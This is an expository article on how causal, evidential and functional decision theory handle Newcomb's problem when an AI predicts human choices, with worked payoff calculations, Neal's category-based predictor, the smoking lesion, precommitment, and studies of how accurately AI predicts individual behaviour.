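# Causal, Evidential and Functional Decision Theory Against an AI That Predicts Human Choices

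## The prediction problem and the three decision theories

Decision theory studies how to choose when the outcome depends partly on things outside the chooser's control. Ordinarily those things are unrelated to what the chooser is likely to do. Rain, for example, is no more likely because someone tends to leave their umbrella at home. But an AI that predicts human behaviour can estimate what a person will do and act on that estimate before she chooses, by setting a price, offering help, making a threat or, in the example philosophers have argued over longest, putting money in a box. Causal, evidential and functional decision theory are three rules for choosing that agree in most everyday choices. In cases like these they can recommend different acts, and the people who follow them can end up with very different amounts of money.

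### Newcomb's problem

The example with the box is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. Nozick's predictor was a being with great predictive powers. In his reply to readers' letters, which Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Nozick suggested imagining the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains. With an AI as the predictor, the problem is as follows.

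A person walks into a room with two boxes, one clear and one opaque. The clear box holds $1,000. Earlier, the AI examined her, and perhaps her history, and forecast what she would do. If it forecast that she would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside. If it forecast that she would take both, it left the opaque box empty. Nobody touches the boxes after that. She can think for as long as she likes before taking either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps what she finds. She knows these rules and how often the AI has been right, but not what it forecast.

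| | AI forecast one-boxing (opaque box full) | AI forecast two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists thirteen conditions a situation must meet to count as a Newcomb problem. Most are routine. For example, the player cares only about the money, she plays once, and causes do not run backwards in time. Two of the conditions need more attention.

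Neal's accuracy condition requires the forecast to be right with the same probability, R, for people who take one box and for people who take two. A high overall hit rate is not enough, because if 99 people in 100 take both boxes, an AI that forecasts two-boxing for everybody is right 99% of the time without any ability to tell the two groups apart.

The other condition is that nothing the person knows about herself should change how likely she thinks a correct forecast is, given either choice. If she believes she is unlike the people on whom the AI built its record, she cannot simply use R as her own probability. Whether she can meet this condition depends on whether the AI predicts from records of similar people or by simulating her reasoning, but the table is the same either way.

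### Evidential decision theory and the accuracy threshold

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), a person chooses the act on whose performance she would expect the best outcome, counting what the act reveals about the forecast. Write V for the money she gets and E for expected value, the average weighted by probability. The rule is then:

EDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | *a*)

The bar means "given that". She treats her own act as a piece of news and works out what else is probably true if the news is true. Let S stand for the small sure sum and L for the large one. If she takes one box, the opaque box is full with probability R. If she takes both, it is full only when the AI has made a mistake, which happens with probability 1 − R. So:

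E(V | one box) = R × L

E(V | both boxes) = (1 − R) × (L + S) + R × S = S + (1 − R) × L

One-boxing comes out ahead when R × L > S + (1 − R) × L. Moving the terms in R to one side gives 2 × R × L > L + S, and hence

R > (L + S) / (2L)

With $1,000 and $1,000,000 the threshold is 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, or 0.5005. A coin toss would score 0.5.

| Accuracy R | Expected, given one box | Expected, given both |
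|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two sums. If the large sum is ten times the small one instead of a thousand times, the threshold rises to 0.55, which is still not much better than chance. Many of the readers who wrote to *Scientific American* worked out the 0.5005 figure and saw no puzzle left. Nozick still saw one. He presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, and he thought the problem needed a predictor that was almost certain to be right. Neal thinks Nozick misjudged how people would choose. In any case, when the large sum is a thousand times the small one, anyone who accepts the formula at an accuracy of 0.99 must also accept it at 0.51.

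The threshold can also be stated without assuming that the AI predicts both choices equally accurately. EDT favours one box when the AI predicts two-boxing for a larger share of two-boxers than of one-boxers, and the difference is more than S/L, here one tenth of a percentage point. If the accuracies are equal, the difference is 2R − 1, which gives the formula above. A very similar quantity determines which theory leaves its followers richer, as discussed below.

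### Causal decision theory and dominance

Under causal decision theory (CDT), a person chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, and she treats the forecast as already settled:

CDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | do(*a*))

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means that she imagines setting the act by hand and lets only its effects change with it. The contents of the opaque box are not among the effects of her choice, since the AI filled the box or left it empty beforehand. Let q be her probability that the box is full. It is the same q whichever act she imagines:

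E(V | do(one box)) = q × L

E(V | do(both boxes)) = q × (L + S) + (1 − q) × S = q × L + S

The second line exceeds the first by S for any q. R appears in neither line, so CDT favours two boxes whether the AI is right 51% or 99.99% of the time. The payoff table shows the same thing without probabilities, since the lower row pays $1,000 more in each column. Taking two boxes therefore dominates taking one, meaning that it is better in every possible state of the world.

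A person who follows CDT, and knows that she does, takes both boxes expecting the AI to have predicted it. At 99% accuracy, she sets q, the probability that the $1 million is in the box, at 0.01, so she expects $11,000 from taking both boxes and $10,000 from taking one. Many people wrote to Nozick thinking they had refuted the dominance argument by pointing out that the predictor would foresee this choice. He replied that the argument's supporters believe they will end up with $1,000 and still think it best to take both boxes.

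A better objection is to the use of dominance. If we relabel the columns "the AI is right" and "the AI is wrong", neither row is better in both columns. One-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000 if the AI is right, but one-boxing yields $0 and two-boxing $1,001,000 if it is wrong. Whether one choice dominates therefore seems to depend on how we draw the table. Perhaps dominance applies only where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, which rules out Newcomb's problem because the box is much more likely to be full given one-boxing. Nozick formulated this restriction in his original essay but rejected it because of cases like the following.

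Nozick imagined a man who knows that one of two men is his father, but not which. One of the two died in his thirties of a painful disease caused by a dominant gene that all his children inherit. The same gene brings a tendency towards the scholarly life. The son is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and somewhat prefers graduate school. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" for him to choose baseball on the ground that choosing graduate school would be evidence that he has the gene, since his choice does not affect which man is his father. Nozick concluded that probabilistic dependence alone is no reason to give up dominance, and that what counts is whether the act influences the state.

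He cautioned, however, that a clear case does not settle an unclear one merely by resembling it, since whatever makes Newcomb's problem harder might also be a reason to decide it differently. Functional decision theory starts from a difference of this kind.

### Functional decision theory

Unlike the gene, which contains no model of the son, an AI that forecasts well may contain a rather good model of the person in front of the boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare the model and the person to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, yet nobody can coherently imagine one giving a different answer to a sum while the other keeps the old one. Likewise, if the AI's model and the person's deliberation carry out the same reasoning, imagining a different conclusion in one means imagining it in both.

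Under functional decision theory (FDT), a person therefore chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure everywhere that anything computes it, including inside the AI's model of her. Let F stand for that output, for the problem she faces:

FDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E(V | do(F = *a*))

The formula has the same form as CDT's, and the "do" works the same way. Under CDT, she imagines setting the movement of her hand while the forecast stays fixed, whereas under FDT she imagines setting the result of her reasoning, which changes both the movement and the forecast. At 99% accuracy, setting F to "one box" makes the opaque box full with probability 0.99, for an expected $990,000. Setting F to "both" lowers that probability to 0.01, for an expected $11,000, so she takes one box.

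EDT gives the same numbers, so FDT and EDT agree in Newcomb's problem, but they disagree in the disease case. (Yudkowsky and Soares use a better-known version in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer.) Whether the son has the gene does not depend on the output of his reasoning, so under FDT he goes to graduate school, as he does under CDT. Under EDT, at least in its simplest form, he plays baseball. Defenders of EDT reply that a man who notices his own pull towards scholarship already has evidence that he may carry the gene, and acting on that pull adds no more. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent following this revised version of EDT would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

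FDT differs from both CDT and EDT in a second case, where the opaque box is made transparent and the AI puts in the million only if it predicts that the person will leave the $1,000 when she sees both boxes full. If she sees the million, under both CDT and EDT she compares $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for leaving the $1,000, so she takes both. Under FDT she compares policies, which are rules for what to do in each possible situation. If the AI is 99% accurate, she averages $990,010 with a policy of leaving the $1,000 when the other box is full and taking both boxes when it is empty. She averages $11,000 with a policy of always taking both boxes. Under FDT she therefore leaves the $1,000 even when she can see the million.

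In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz, a philosopher who had refereed the work for a journal, finds this recommendation insane. He grants that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other would accept. His technical objection is harder to dismiss. If a procedure yields "one box" on a given input, it does so as a matter of mathematics. Supposing that it yields "both" is therefore supposing a mathematical falsehood, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including that the box would be empty and that it would be full. Schwarz asks why the theory does not instead use a supposition that is at least possible, such as "I am the kind of person who takes both".

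Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this. Their formula needs a map of what depends on the decision procedure's output, and they say that working out such a map from evidence is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a later work on learning agents, describes these "logical counterfactuals" as FDT's most problematic element and tries to do without them, using a form of EDT meant to capture some of the same intuitions. The gap matters little in the basic Newcomb problem, where the map is given as part of the story, but it will matter more when nobody knows what the AI's forecast is based on.

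### The better act and the richer chooser

If the opaque box is full, a two-boxer leaves with $1,001,000 and a one-boxer with $1,000,000. If it is empty, the two-boxer leaves with $1,000 and the one-boxer with nothing. With the contents of the box held fixed, two-boxing is therefore always better by $1,000.

Suppose a thousand habitual one-boxers and a thousand habitual two-boxers face an AI that predicts 99% of each group correctly. Among the one-boxers, 990 leave with $1,000,000 and 10 with nothing. Among the two-boxers, 990 leave with $1,000 and 10 with $1,001,000. The one-boxers average $990,000 and the two-boxers $11,000.

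Both comparisons are correct. The dispute is over which of them a theory of rational choice should use. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) gave the dispute its name, from the taunt one-boxers aim at two-boxers: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? Lewis, a two-boxer, replied that he and his friends never had a choice about the million, because it wasn't in the box when they came to choose. The predictor had reserved the riches for irrational people. Lewis was drawing on Allan Gibbard and William Harper, also defenders of CDT, who had concluded that someone who predicts well and rewards the irrationality he predicts will make irrational people rich. William Bamberger, an economist among the *Scientific American* correspondents, had made the related objection that the one-boxer's calculation compares the average takings of two groups, when the question is what a given individual would get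 from each choice.

Lewis then asked whether defenders of EDT had to accept his moral. He hoped both sides could agree that, whatever rationality turns out to be, a good enough predictor could reward irrationality. To test this, he imagined the predictor announcing that it will now leave the million only for people it expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard. If taking both boxes is irrational by that standard, the million goes to people the predictor expects to take both. Taking both then becomes excellent evidence of a million, so EDT favours it and it is no longer irrational. The same thing happens if one starts by assuming that one-boxing is irrational. The announcement contradicts itself, so a believer in EDT can deny that a predictor could ever make following her standard leave her worse off, except by surprise. Lewis called the result a standoff.

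Yudkowsky and Soares defend one-boxing by distinguishing fair problems from unfair ones. On their view, a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on the person's behaviour in it, and in fair problems getting rich is evidence of choosing well. Newcomb's problem meets this condition because the AI would fill the box for any one-boxer, whatever reasoning led to that choice. They contrast it with a predictor that enriches only people who follow "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of picking whichever act comes first in the alphabet. Those people would be rich because of how they decide, and nobody would think better of the rule. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. For example, an AI could punish anyone who acts as a copy of a particular person would. This seems unfair to that person, even though the AI responds only to what people do.

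Causalists have also questioned whether wealth is the right measure of rationality. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer conclude that the mark of rationality is creating wealth in the long run, as opposed to having it. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, uses the taunt against EDT, describing a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, and remarks that one can find such a case for almost any pair of theories. Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, argues that the taunt does not settle whether CDT is adequate, a conclusion Lewis also reached.

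The taunt, then, has not persuaded many people who did not already agree with it about which act is rational. The difference in money is still real, though, and it matters to somebody deciding what habits to acquire or to teach her children. Schwarz agrees that an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its whole life should take into account which situations the agent's dispositions will get it into. He thinks that what the engineer should build depends on the agent's surroundings, which might include somebody who punishes followers of FDT.

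### How far holding a theory changes the forecast

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) objects that philosophers repeatedly claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes a measure that makes the engineer's question exact. A theory's performance is the average amount people would take home if a policy-maker got a whole population to follow it, for instance through schooling.

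In his model of Newcomb's problem the AI's forecast may draw on two sources. One is background, such as age, sex and education, which may also influence which theory a person holds. The other is the theory itself, in so far as it shows in something the AI can measure, such as eye movements or brain activity. Sjölander assumes that people's beliefs about the set-up are correct, that the AI is accurate enough for followers of EDT to take one box, and that two theories that recommend the same act draw the same forecast. Let Δ (delta) be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast rises when the policy-maker moves everybody from EDT to CDT. The move gains each person the sure sum S and costs her, on average, Δ × L. CDT therefore leaves the population richer when

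Δ < S / L

With the usual payoffs, the two populations do equally well when Δ is 0.001. If the theory people hold fully determines the forecast, Δ is 1 and the EDT population is ahead by $999,000 per person. If the forecast depends on background alone, Δ is 0 and the CDT population is ahead by $1,000 per person, because the AI fills the boxes the same way whichever theory people hold, and those who take both boxes collect the extra $1,000.

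S/L is also the threshold that the gap had to pass for EDT to favour one box, but EDT uses a different gap. It uses the gap in forecasts between people who happen to one-box and people who happen to two-box, whereas the policy-maker needs the gap that teaching would produce. In a population where background shapes people's choices, an AI that looks only at background can be highly accurate, so that the first gap is close to 1 while the second is 0. The "Why ain'cha rich" argument relies on inferring the second gap from the first. This inference is fair when the AI's accuracy comes from detecting how people decide, but mistaken when it comes from their schooling.

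Sjölander does not include FDT in the comparison, but his result bears on it. Where Δ is 0 because nothing in the forecast depends on the output of a person's reasoning, FDT's formula favours taking both boxes. Where the forecast follows that output closely, the formula favours taking only one. A population of FDT followers would then do as well as followers of the better of the other two theories in both extreme cases, provided its members could tell which case they were in, which nobody yet knows how to do in general.

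The threshold of 0.001 is very low, so an AI needs to detect only a little about how a person decides for one-boxers to come out ahead. When Δ is one percentage point, they lead by $9,000 per person. The threshold rises as the ratio of the large sum to the small one falls, reaching 0.1 when the ratio is ten to one.

### Commitment, precommitment and randomization

The discussion so far treats a person's way of deciding as given or as assigned by a policy-maker. She may also try to shape it herself, and what she can achieve then depends on the order of events. The AI first gathers its information, then makes its forecast and fills the box or leaves it empty, and then she chooses.

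A commitment prevents her from later departing from an act she has chosen, or penalizes her for doing so. For example, she might sign a contract that fines her $5,000 for touching the clear box. If she signs after the AI has gathered its information, the contract cannot affect the forecast, so according to CDT she loses $1,000 by signing. Under EDT or FDT she would have taken one box anyway, so the contract doesn't change her choice.

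The three theories no longer disagree if she can precommit, that is, bind herself by contract to take one box before the AI gathers its information, because the contract is then among the causes of the forecast. Suppose the AI is as accurate about people who have bound themselves as about everyone else. Without a contract, a follower of CDT can expect S + (1 − R) × L, or $11,000 at 99% accuracy. With one, she can expect R × L, or $990,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it. The contract has some value to her at any accuracy above 50.05%. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the same person would refuse a contract never to smoke in the lesion case, since it would do nothing for her health. They count it against CDT that its followers would pay to bind themselves, because a follower of FDT gets the same money without a contract.

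Making the contract early does not help her if the AI never learns of it. The contract is worth making only if it raises the probability of a full box by more than S/L, the same threshold as before. A secret agreement with a friend that leaves no trace for the AI to find costs her $1,000, however early she makes it. Some of the *Scientific American* readers planned, if the prediction came after they had begun to think about the problem, to resolve to take one box, let the predictor notice, and change their minds at the last minute. Nozick commented that they underestimated the predictor.

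A person randomizes by letting a chance device decide, with probabilities she has set. If the device is unpredictable, its result comes too late to affect the forecast. The probabilities can affect the forecast if she has already chosen them, or is disposed to choose them, when the AI gathers its information, and the AI can detect this. Her gain from randomizing depends on how the AI turns a probability into a forecast.

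*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) includes a Newcomb test in which the predictor reads the chooser's probability p of taking one box, and forecasts one-boxing with probability p × (2R − 1) + (1 − R). The chance of a full box rises linearly with p, and so does her expected money whenever R is above the threshold. The best p is therefore 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, and a mixture is never better than both.

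Other AIs might predict whichever choice is more likely. Neal describes a population in which half the people take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the halves apart and forecasts this way is right 80% of the time. A person in the first half always finds the million and also takes the $1,000 one time in five, for an average of $1,000,200. For cases between these extremes, Sjölander's general condition is that the chooser should raise her chance of taking both boxes until one more percentage point would raise the chance of an empty box by S/L of a percentage point.

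In Nozick's own version, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that somebody will leave the choice to chance. Neal thinks this rule is unmotivated and compares it to punishing people for using logarithms while they deliberate. But an AI's designer could easily adopt it. Randomizing earns a person less than $1,000 on top of the million if the AI rounds, but costs her the million if the AI follows Nozick's rule.

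## An AI that predicts from records of similar people

An AI can predict a person's choice from the past choices of similar people, without modeling how she reasons. Neal describes how someone with enough money and few scruples could use such predictions to build a real Newcomb problem with present-day technology, and he argues that people facing it should take both boxes. Every step of his scheme is known, including why one-boxers end up richer.

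### Sorting people into categories

The AI first sorts the population by attributes it can look up or measure. Neal's illustration uses four: whether a person was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall, and has a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. These make sixteen categories, and the AI then needs the share of each category that takes one box. An attribute can improve the prediction even if it doesn't influence the choice. Height probably has little influence, but shorter people are more often women, and women may choose differently from men on average.

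His simplest example has two categories. The first holds 80% of the population, and 5% of its members take one box. The second holds the other 20%, and 55% of its members take one box. A population of 1,000 would then include 150 one-boxers, 40 in the first category and 110 in the second.

The obvious method is to forecast whatever most people in the category do. The AI then gets 110 of the 150 one-boxers right (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). To meet Neal's condition of equal accuracy, the AI has to do better with the one-boxers at the expense of the two-boxers. It does so by randomizing its own forecasts. It still forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the second category, and it now forecasts one-boxing for a random share p of the first as well. The two accuracies are equal when

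(110 + 40p) / 150 = 760 × (1 − p) / 850

which gives p = 0.139 and an accuracy R of 0.770. No other pair of forecasting probabilities gives a higher equal accuracy. The AI's overall hit rate falls from 87% to 77%, which is worse than the 85% it would score by forecasting two-boxing for everybody.

With the usual sums in the boxes, people end up as follows.

| | First category | Second category | Everyone |
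|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers, of 1,000 people | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Two-boxers, of 1,000 people | 760 | 90 | 850 |
| Chance of a full box | 13.9% | 100% | 31.1% |
| Average for one-boxers | $139,000 | $1,000,000 | $770,000 |
| Average for two-boxers | $140,000 | $1,001,000 | $231,000 |

On average, one-boxers get $539,000 more than two-boxers in the population as a whole, but $1,000 less within each category. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens because 73% of one-boxers belong to the category with full boxes, compared with 11% of two-boxers. Giving up the $1,000 could not have moved anyone from the category with empty boxes to the one with full boxes.

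An AI can be much more accurate without understanding anyone better. In another of Neal's examples, a tenth of the population belongs to a category in which 40% take one box, and everyone else always takes both. The AI predicts one-boxing for 94% of the small category, although most of its members take both boxes, and its overall accuracy is still 94%.

Twenty yes-or-no attributes would make more than a million categories, too many to fill with observations. Neal proposes fitting a simple statistical model that estimates each person's chance of one-boxing, then using ranges of that estimate as the categories.

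### Knowing one's own category

The Newcomb problem disappears if she knows which category she is in and how the AI treats it, because she then takes both boxes under EDT as well as CDT. If she is in the second category, she knows that the opaque box is full. If she is in the first, the chance that it is full is 13.9% whatever she does.

Neal finds this flaw in a quiz show that Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) invented in *The philosopher's paradox* to argue for one-boxing. An oracle who is right 99% of the time interviews two contestants. A single parent takes one box and wins $1 million. A philosophy student, whom the oracle asked only whether she studied philosophy, takes both and wins only $1,000. But if philosophy students nearly always take both boxes and she knows it, she can work out before she chooses that the million-dollar box is empty, so taking both gets her the only money she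 could win.

If she doesn't know her category, perhaps because the AI sorts people by a gene variant, her choice is evidence about it. Given that she takes one box, the probability that she is in the second category is 110/150, and the probability of a full box is 0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.77. Given that she takes both, the probability that she is in the second category is 90/850, and the probability of a full box is 0.23. EDT uses these conditional probabilities and favours taking one box.

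Most real cases would lie somewhere in between. She may know her category without knowing how its members choose, in which case she can learn something about them from her own choice. Neal calculates how likely she should then think the forecast is to be right, if the AI's accuracy is 0.7. With two equally large categories and no idea how the members of either choose, her probability should still be 0.7. If she knows that her category holds only a fifth of the population, it drops to 0.63. Private knowledge that places her in a distinct fifth of the population, such as having developed a headache while deliberating, can lower it to 0.56.

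In the most lopsided of his examples, the forecast is right with probability 0.77 if she takes one box and only 0.29 if she takes both. This case doesn't meet his definition of a Newcomb problem, but the theories still disagree. The chance of a full box is 0.77 given one-boxing and 0.71 given two-boxing, and EDT needs a difference of only 0.001 to recommend one-boxing. The conflict therefore goes away only if she already knows so much about herself that her choice gives her almost no further evidence about whether the box is full.

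### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The smoking lesion, which is similar to Nozick's gene case but better known, has the same structure as the category problem. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, a lesion causes a love of smoking and also causes fatal lung cancer in 99% of those who have it. Only 1% of other people get the cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the person deciding, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Almost everyone agrees that she should smoke, but according to EDT in its simplest form she should refrain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion and will therefore probably get cancer.

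Defenders of EDT answer as they did for the man drawn to scholarship, with what is called the tickle defence. Once she has noticed her craving (the "tickle"), she has already received the bad news:

P(cancer | craving, smokes) = P(cancer | craving, refrains)

Her act gives her no further evidence, so EDT permits smoking. The same reasoning applies to an AI that bases its prediction on her first inclination towards one box or two. If she can tell what that inclination was, her final choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

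The tickle defence needs a cause that works through something the agent can notice before she acts. In Neal's scheme, everyone wants the money and has the same beliefs about the set-up, so people in different categories must differ in how they reason. He constructs a similar lesion case in which everybody wants to smoke and knows the statistics, but people with the lesion tend to adopt a decision rule that favours smoking. The lesion produces no craving for the agent to notice, and she learns which rule she follows only by deciding.

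Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT and whose 2014 book Neal quotes, dismissed such a lesion as absurd because a realistic one would also promote smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation. Neal answers that one can just as well imagine a world where everyone has heard of it. Ellery Eells objected that rational people would all use the same rule, with or without the lesion. Neal replies that the decades of argument over Newcomb's problem show that careful people make lasting mistakes about decision theory, whichever side is right. He would still smoke. He concedes that a defender of EDT might not, but says she must then explain why it should matter so much how the lesion leads to the act.

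### The common-cause argument

To connect the lesion case to Newcomb's problem, Neal introduces an "impersonal" version in which the AI makes one prediction for everybody. It fills every opaque box if most of the population are one-boxers and leaves every box empty otherwise. The participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which. Someone who considers herself typical will treat her own choice as evidence of the majority's, so by EDT's formula one-boxing is worth $800,000 to her and two-boxing $201,000. Yet in either population the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers, so the one-boxers can't ask them "Why ain'cha rich?" The two-category example amounts to two such populations side by side, one much luckier than the other.

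His last step is to imagine a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The Italians mostly eat spaghetti, attend Catholic churches and have read *The Divine Comedy*, while the Norwegians mostly don't eat spaghetti, are Protestants and have read *Peer Gynt*. They differ in many other ways, some of which affect how they approach Newcomb's problem. The AI predicts with 80% accuracy from some unknown source, which could be church membership lists, library loans, restaurant orders or bowling scores. A townswoman about to take both boxes expects the opaque one to be empty but can only guess why. Perhaps a book, or talk about predestination after church, shaped both her thinking and her neighbours'.

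Neal argues that if she knew exactly which causes linked her choice to the forecast, she would see that she should take both boxes, just as the smoker should smoke. That holds for every causal story she might discover, so she should take both boxes even when she doesn't know which story is true. He thinks people find this hard to accept because there are so many possible stories, whereas the lesion case has only two possibilities, both easy to picture.

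The philosopher John Pollock had made the argument with a single gene that comes in a one-boxing and a two-boxing variant. If a test showed the chooser which variant she had, she would take both boxes whatever the result, so she might as well take both without the test. Ahmed replies, as quoted by Neal, that she faces different problems before and after the test. Her act is a symptom of what is in the box only before the test, so different acts can be rational at the two times, unless one assumes from the start that only causal influence counts, which is the point in dispute.

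The reply is consistent, but it has an odd consequence. Neal supposes that in the lesion case a follower of EDT would buy the test and then smoke whatever the result, but in the two-category example, at least, she would pay to avoid the test. If she takes one box without learning her category, she expects $770,000. If she learns her category and then takes both boxes, she expects $140,000 with probability 0.8 and $1,001,000 with probability 0.2, or about $312,000 overall. As long as the offer of a test tells her nothing about her category, she should be willing to pay almost $458,000 not to see the result, although seeing it would not change the amount in the box.

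Viger and colleagues accept that there is a common cause but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that a rational person's decision has to cohere with the rest of her psychology, which the oracle has already read. They compare the decision to the follow-through of a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has gone, yet a player who plans to stop her swing at impact will hit the ball badly. This is a good argument if the AI detects how she reasons, but it gives little support to the one-boxers in the first category. Their psychology differs from their neighbours' in the relevant way, but the AI treats them all alike.

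### Functional decision theory and a predictor without a model

Under FDT, a person smokes in the smoking lesion problem but takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares justify smoking by counting the lesion's connection to her choice as merely statistical. An AI that looks up her category is a predictor, like the one in Newcomb's problem, but its connection to her is also only statistical. The Newcomb example therefore supports taking one box, while the lesion example supports taking both.

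The philosopher William MacAskill raises this problem in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor knows only the person's nationality. The predictor does not run anything like the person's reasoning, so on the most natural reading FDT favours taking two boxes. MacAskill thinks the same is true of most ways of predicting people, and that FDT then loses much of its motivation, because its main attraction was that it recommended one box. He adds that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction. If one gradually changed a lesion that produces such a regularity into something more like a reasoner, a tiny physical difference would at some point have to change FDT's verdict.

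*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* defends taking both boxes against this predictor. It proposes a version of FDT in which a correlation counts only if the person can influence it by choosing differently. A correlation with her nationality or a gene fails this test, while a correlation with a simulation of her passes. The flip in FDT's advice is then not a problem, since it comes at the point where her way of choosing starts to affect the forecast. A Scot who understands this predictor takes both boxes and does best of all, because it has filled her box based on how other Scots choose.

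*FDT fails to get the answer Y&S want in most instances*, a direct reply to MacAskill, is more tentative. Perhaps a tenth of Scots read the same fairy tale as children, and it shaped how they reason about such problems. Imagining that she reasons to a different choice may then mean imagining that they do too, but the reply suggests that a tenth may be too few to change the AI's prediction.

With Neal's randomized forecasts, there is no threshold to cross, because the AI's probabilities shift smoothly with the rates in its records. Suppose a tenth of the first category switches from two boxes to one along with her, raising its one-boxing rate from 5% to 15%, and the AI again picks the best equal accuracy. That accuracy falls to 0.63, but the chance of a full box in the first category rises from 14% to 29%. The increase is worth $150,000 to her, and she gives up $1,000 to get it. At these stakes,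 four like-minded people in ten thousand would be enough for FDT to favour one box. The verdict therefore depends almost entirely on whether the other people's choices in the AI's records count as outputs of her own decision procedure, which neither side has a method for settling.

If the AI looks only at a person's category, a contract to take one box just costs her $1,000, like any other contract the AI never sees. Randomizing costs her $10 for every percentage point of probability she puts on one box. She would do better to change category before the AI gathers its information. Moving from the first category to the second is worth $861,000. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* says that the English could get rich by faking a Scottish accent if it fooled the predictor, but that the predictor would then really be basing its prediction on accent.

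The people in a category could also gain if they all started taking only one box before the AI collected its records. But each of them would then do better still by taking both boxes while the others took one.

### How accurately AI predicts individuals

The 0.77 comes from rates that Neal made up for illustration. Measured accuracies exist mainly for survey answers and laboratory tasks. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a language model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and experimental results. They gave it part of a person's record and had it predict answers they had held back. Across 29 kinds of data, it was right 50.4% of the time on average. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored between 39% and 42%, and Chiron's base model scored 38%. On four questionnaires left out of its prediction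 training, Chiron's score fell to 39%, against 31% to 37% for the others. Some of the questions have five or ten possible answers, so these scores are not comparable with R, for which a coin toss gives 50%.

Other researchers build a copy of one real respondent, often called a digital twin, and check its answers against hers. People do not always agree with themselves, so the copy is scored relative to how often the person repeats her own answers two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports earlier results on this scale, where 1.0 means that the copy matches a person as well as she matches herself. On a general social survey, copies built from interviews scored 0.83, and copies that also had survey answers scored 0.86. Copies that had only demographic facts scored 0.74, so those facts alone were enough for most of the success. On economic games, which are closer to Newcomb's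 problem than opinion questions are, the score was 0.66. A second project, with 2,058 Americans, reached an accuracy of about 0.72, or 0.88 after adjusting for the respondents' own consistency, which implies that they repeated only about 82% of their answers.

Predicting a choice in one task from behaviour in a different one is harder. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) recorded 261,551 decisions by 591 people who each worked through several tasks, such as gambles, learning problems and dividing money. For people who were not in its training data, their model predicted choices modestly better than Centaur, an earlier model trained on human choices. *S1CogBench* (2026) includes a task with four options, so guessing would give each a probability of 25%. The openly available model that predicted people best, which was trained on human choices, gave the option they chose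 a typical probability of about 26%. The model that was best at doing the task predicted people's choices worse than guessing would have.

Copies also tend to resemble one another too much. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that the twins' average scores were close to those of the people they copied, but the twins' answers varied less than the people's did. An AI with this fault could miss most of the people who make the less common choice.

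These results don't rule out a Newcomb problem, since the theories recommend different choices once accuracy passes 0.5005. They do suggest that forecasts of a single choice by a particular person are far below the 99% accuracy in the philosophers' examples. Firms already act on much less accurate forecasts. A lender who refuses a loan because of a low credit score has compared the applicant with earlier borrowers and acted before she could repay or default. *Synthetic Personalities* notes that many companies already hold suitable records on individuals, from loyalty programmes and repeated surveys, though published research has not yet built copies from them. Ye and colleagues restrict Chiron to scientific research and rule out its use for decisions about hiring, credit or insurance.

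### Announcing the accuracy

The people in these tests made their choices without considering a forecast about themselves. In Newcomb's problem, the chooser knows how accurate the AI is, and this may change her choice. If enough people respond to the announced accuracy, the rates in the AI's records change, and the announced figure may no longer be accurate.

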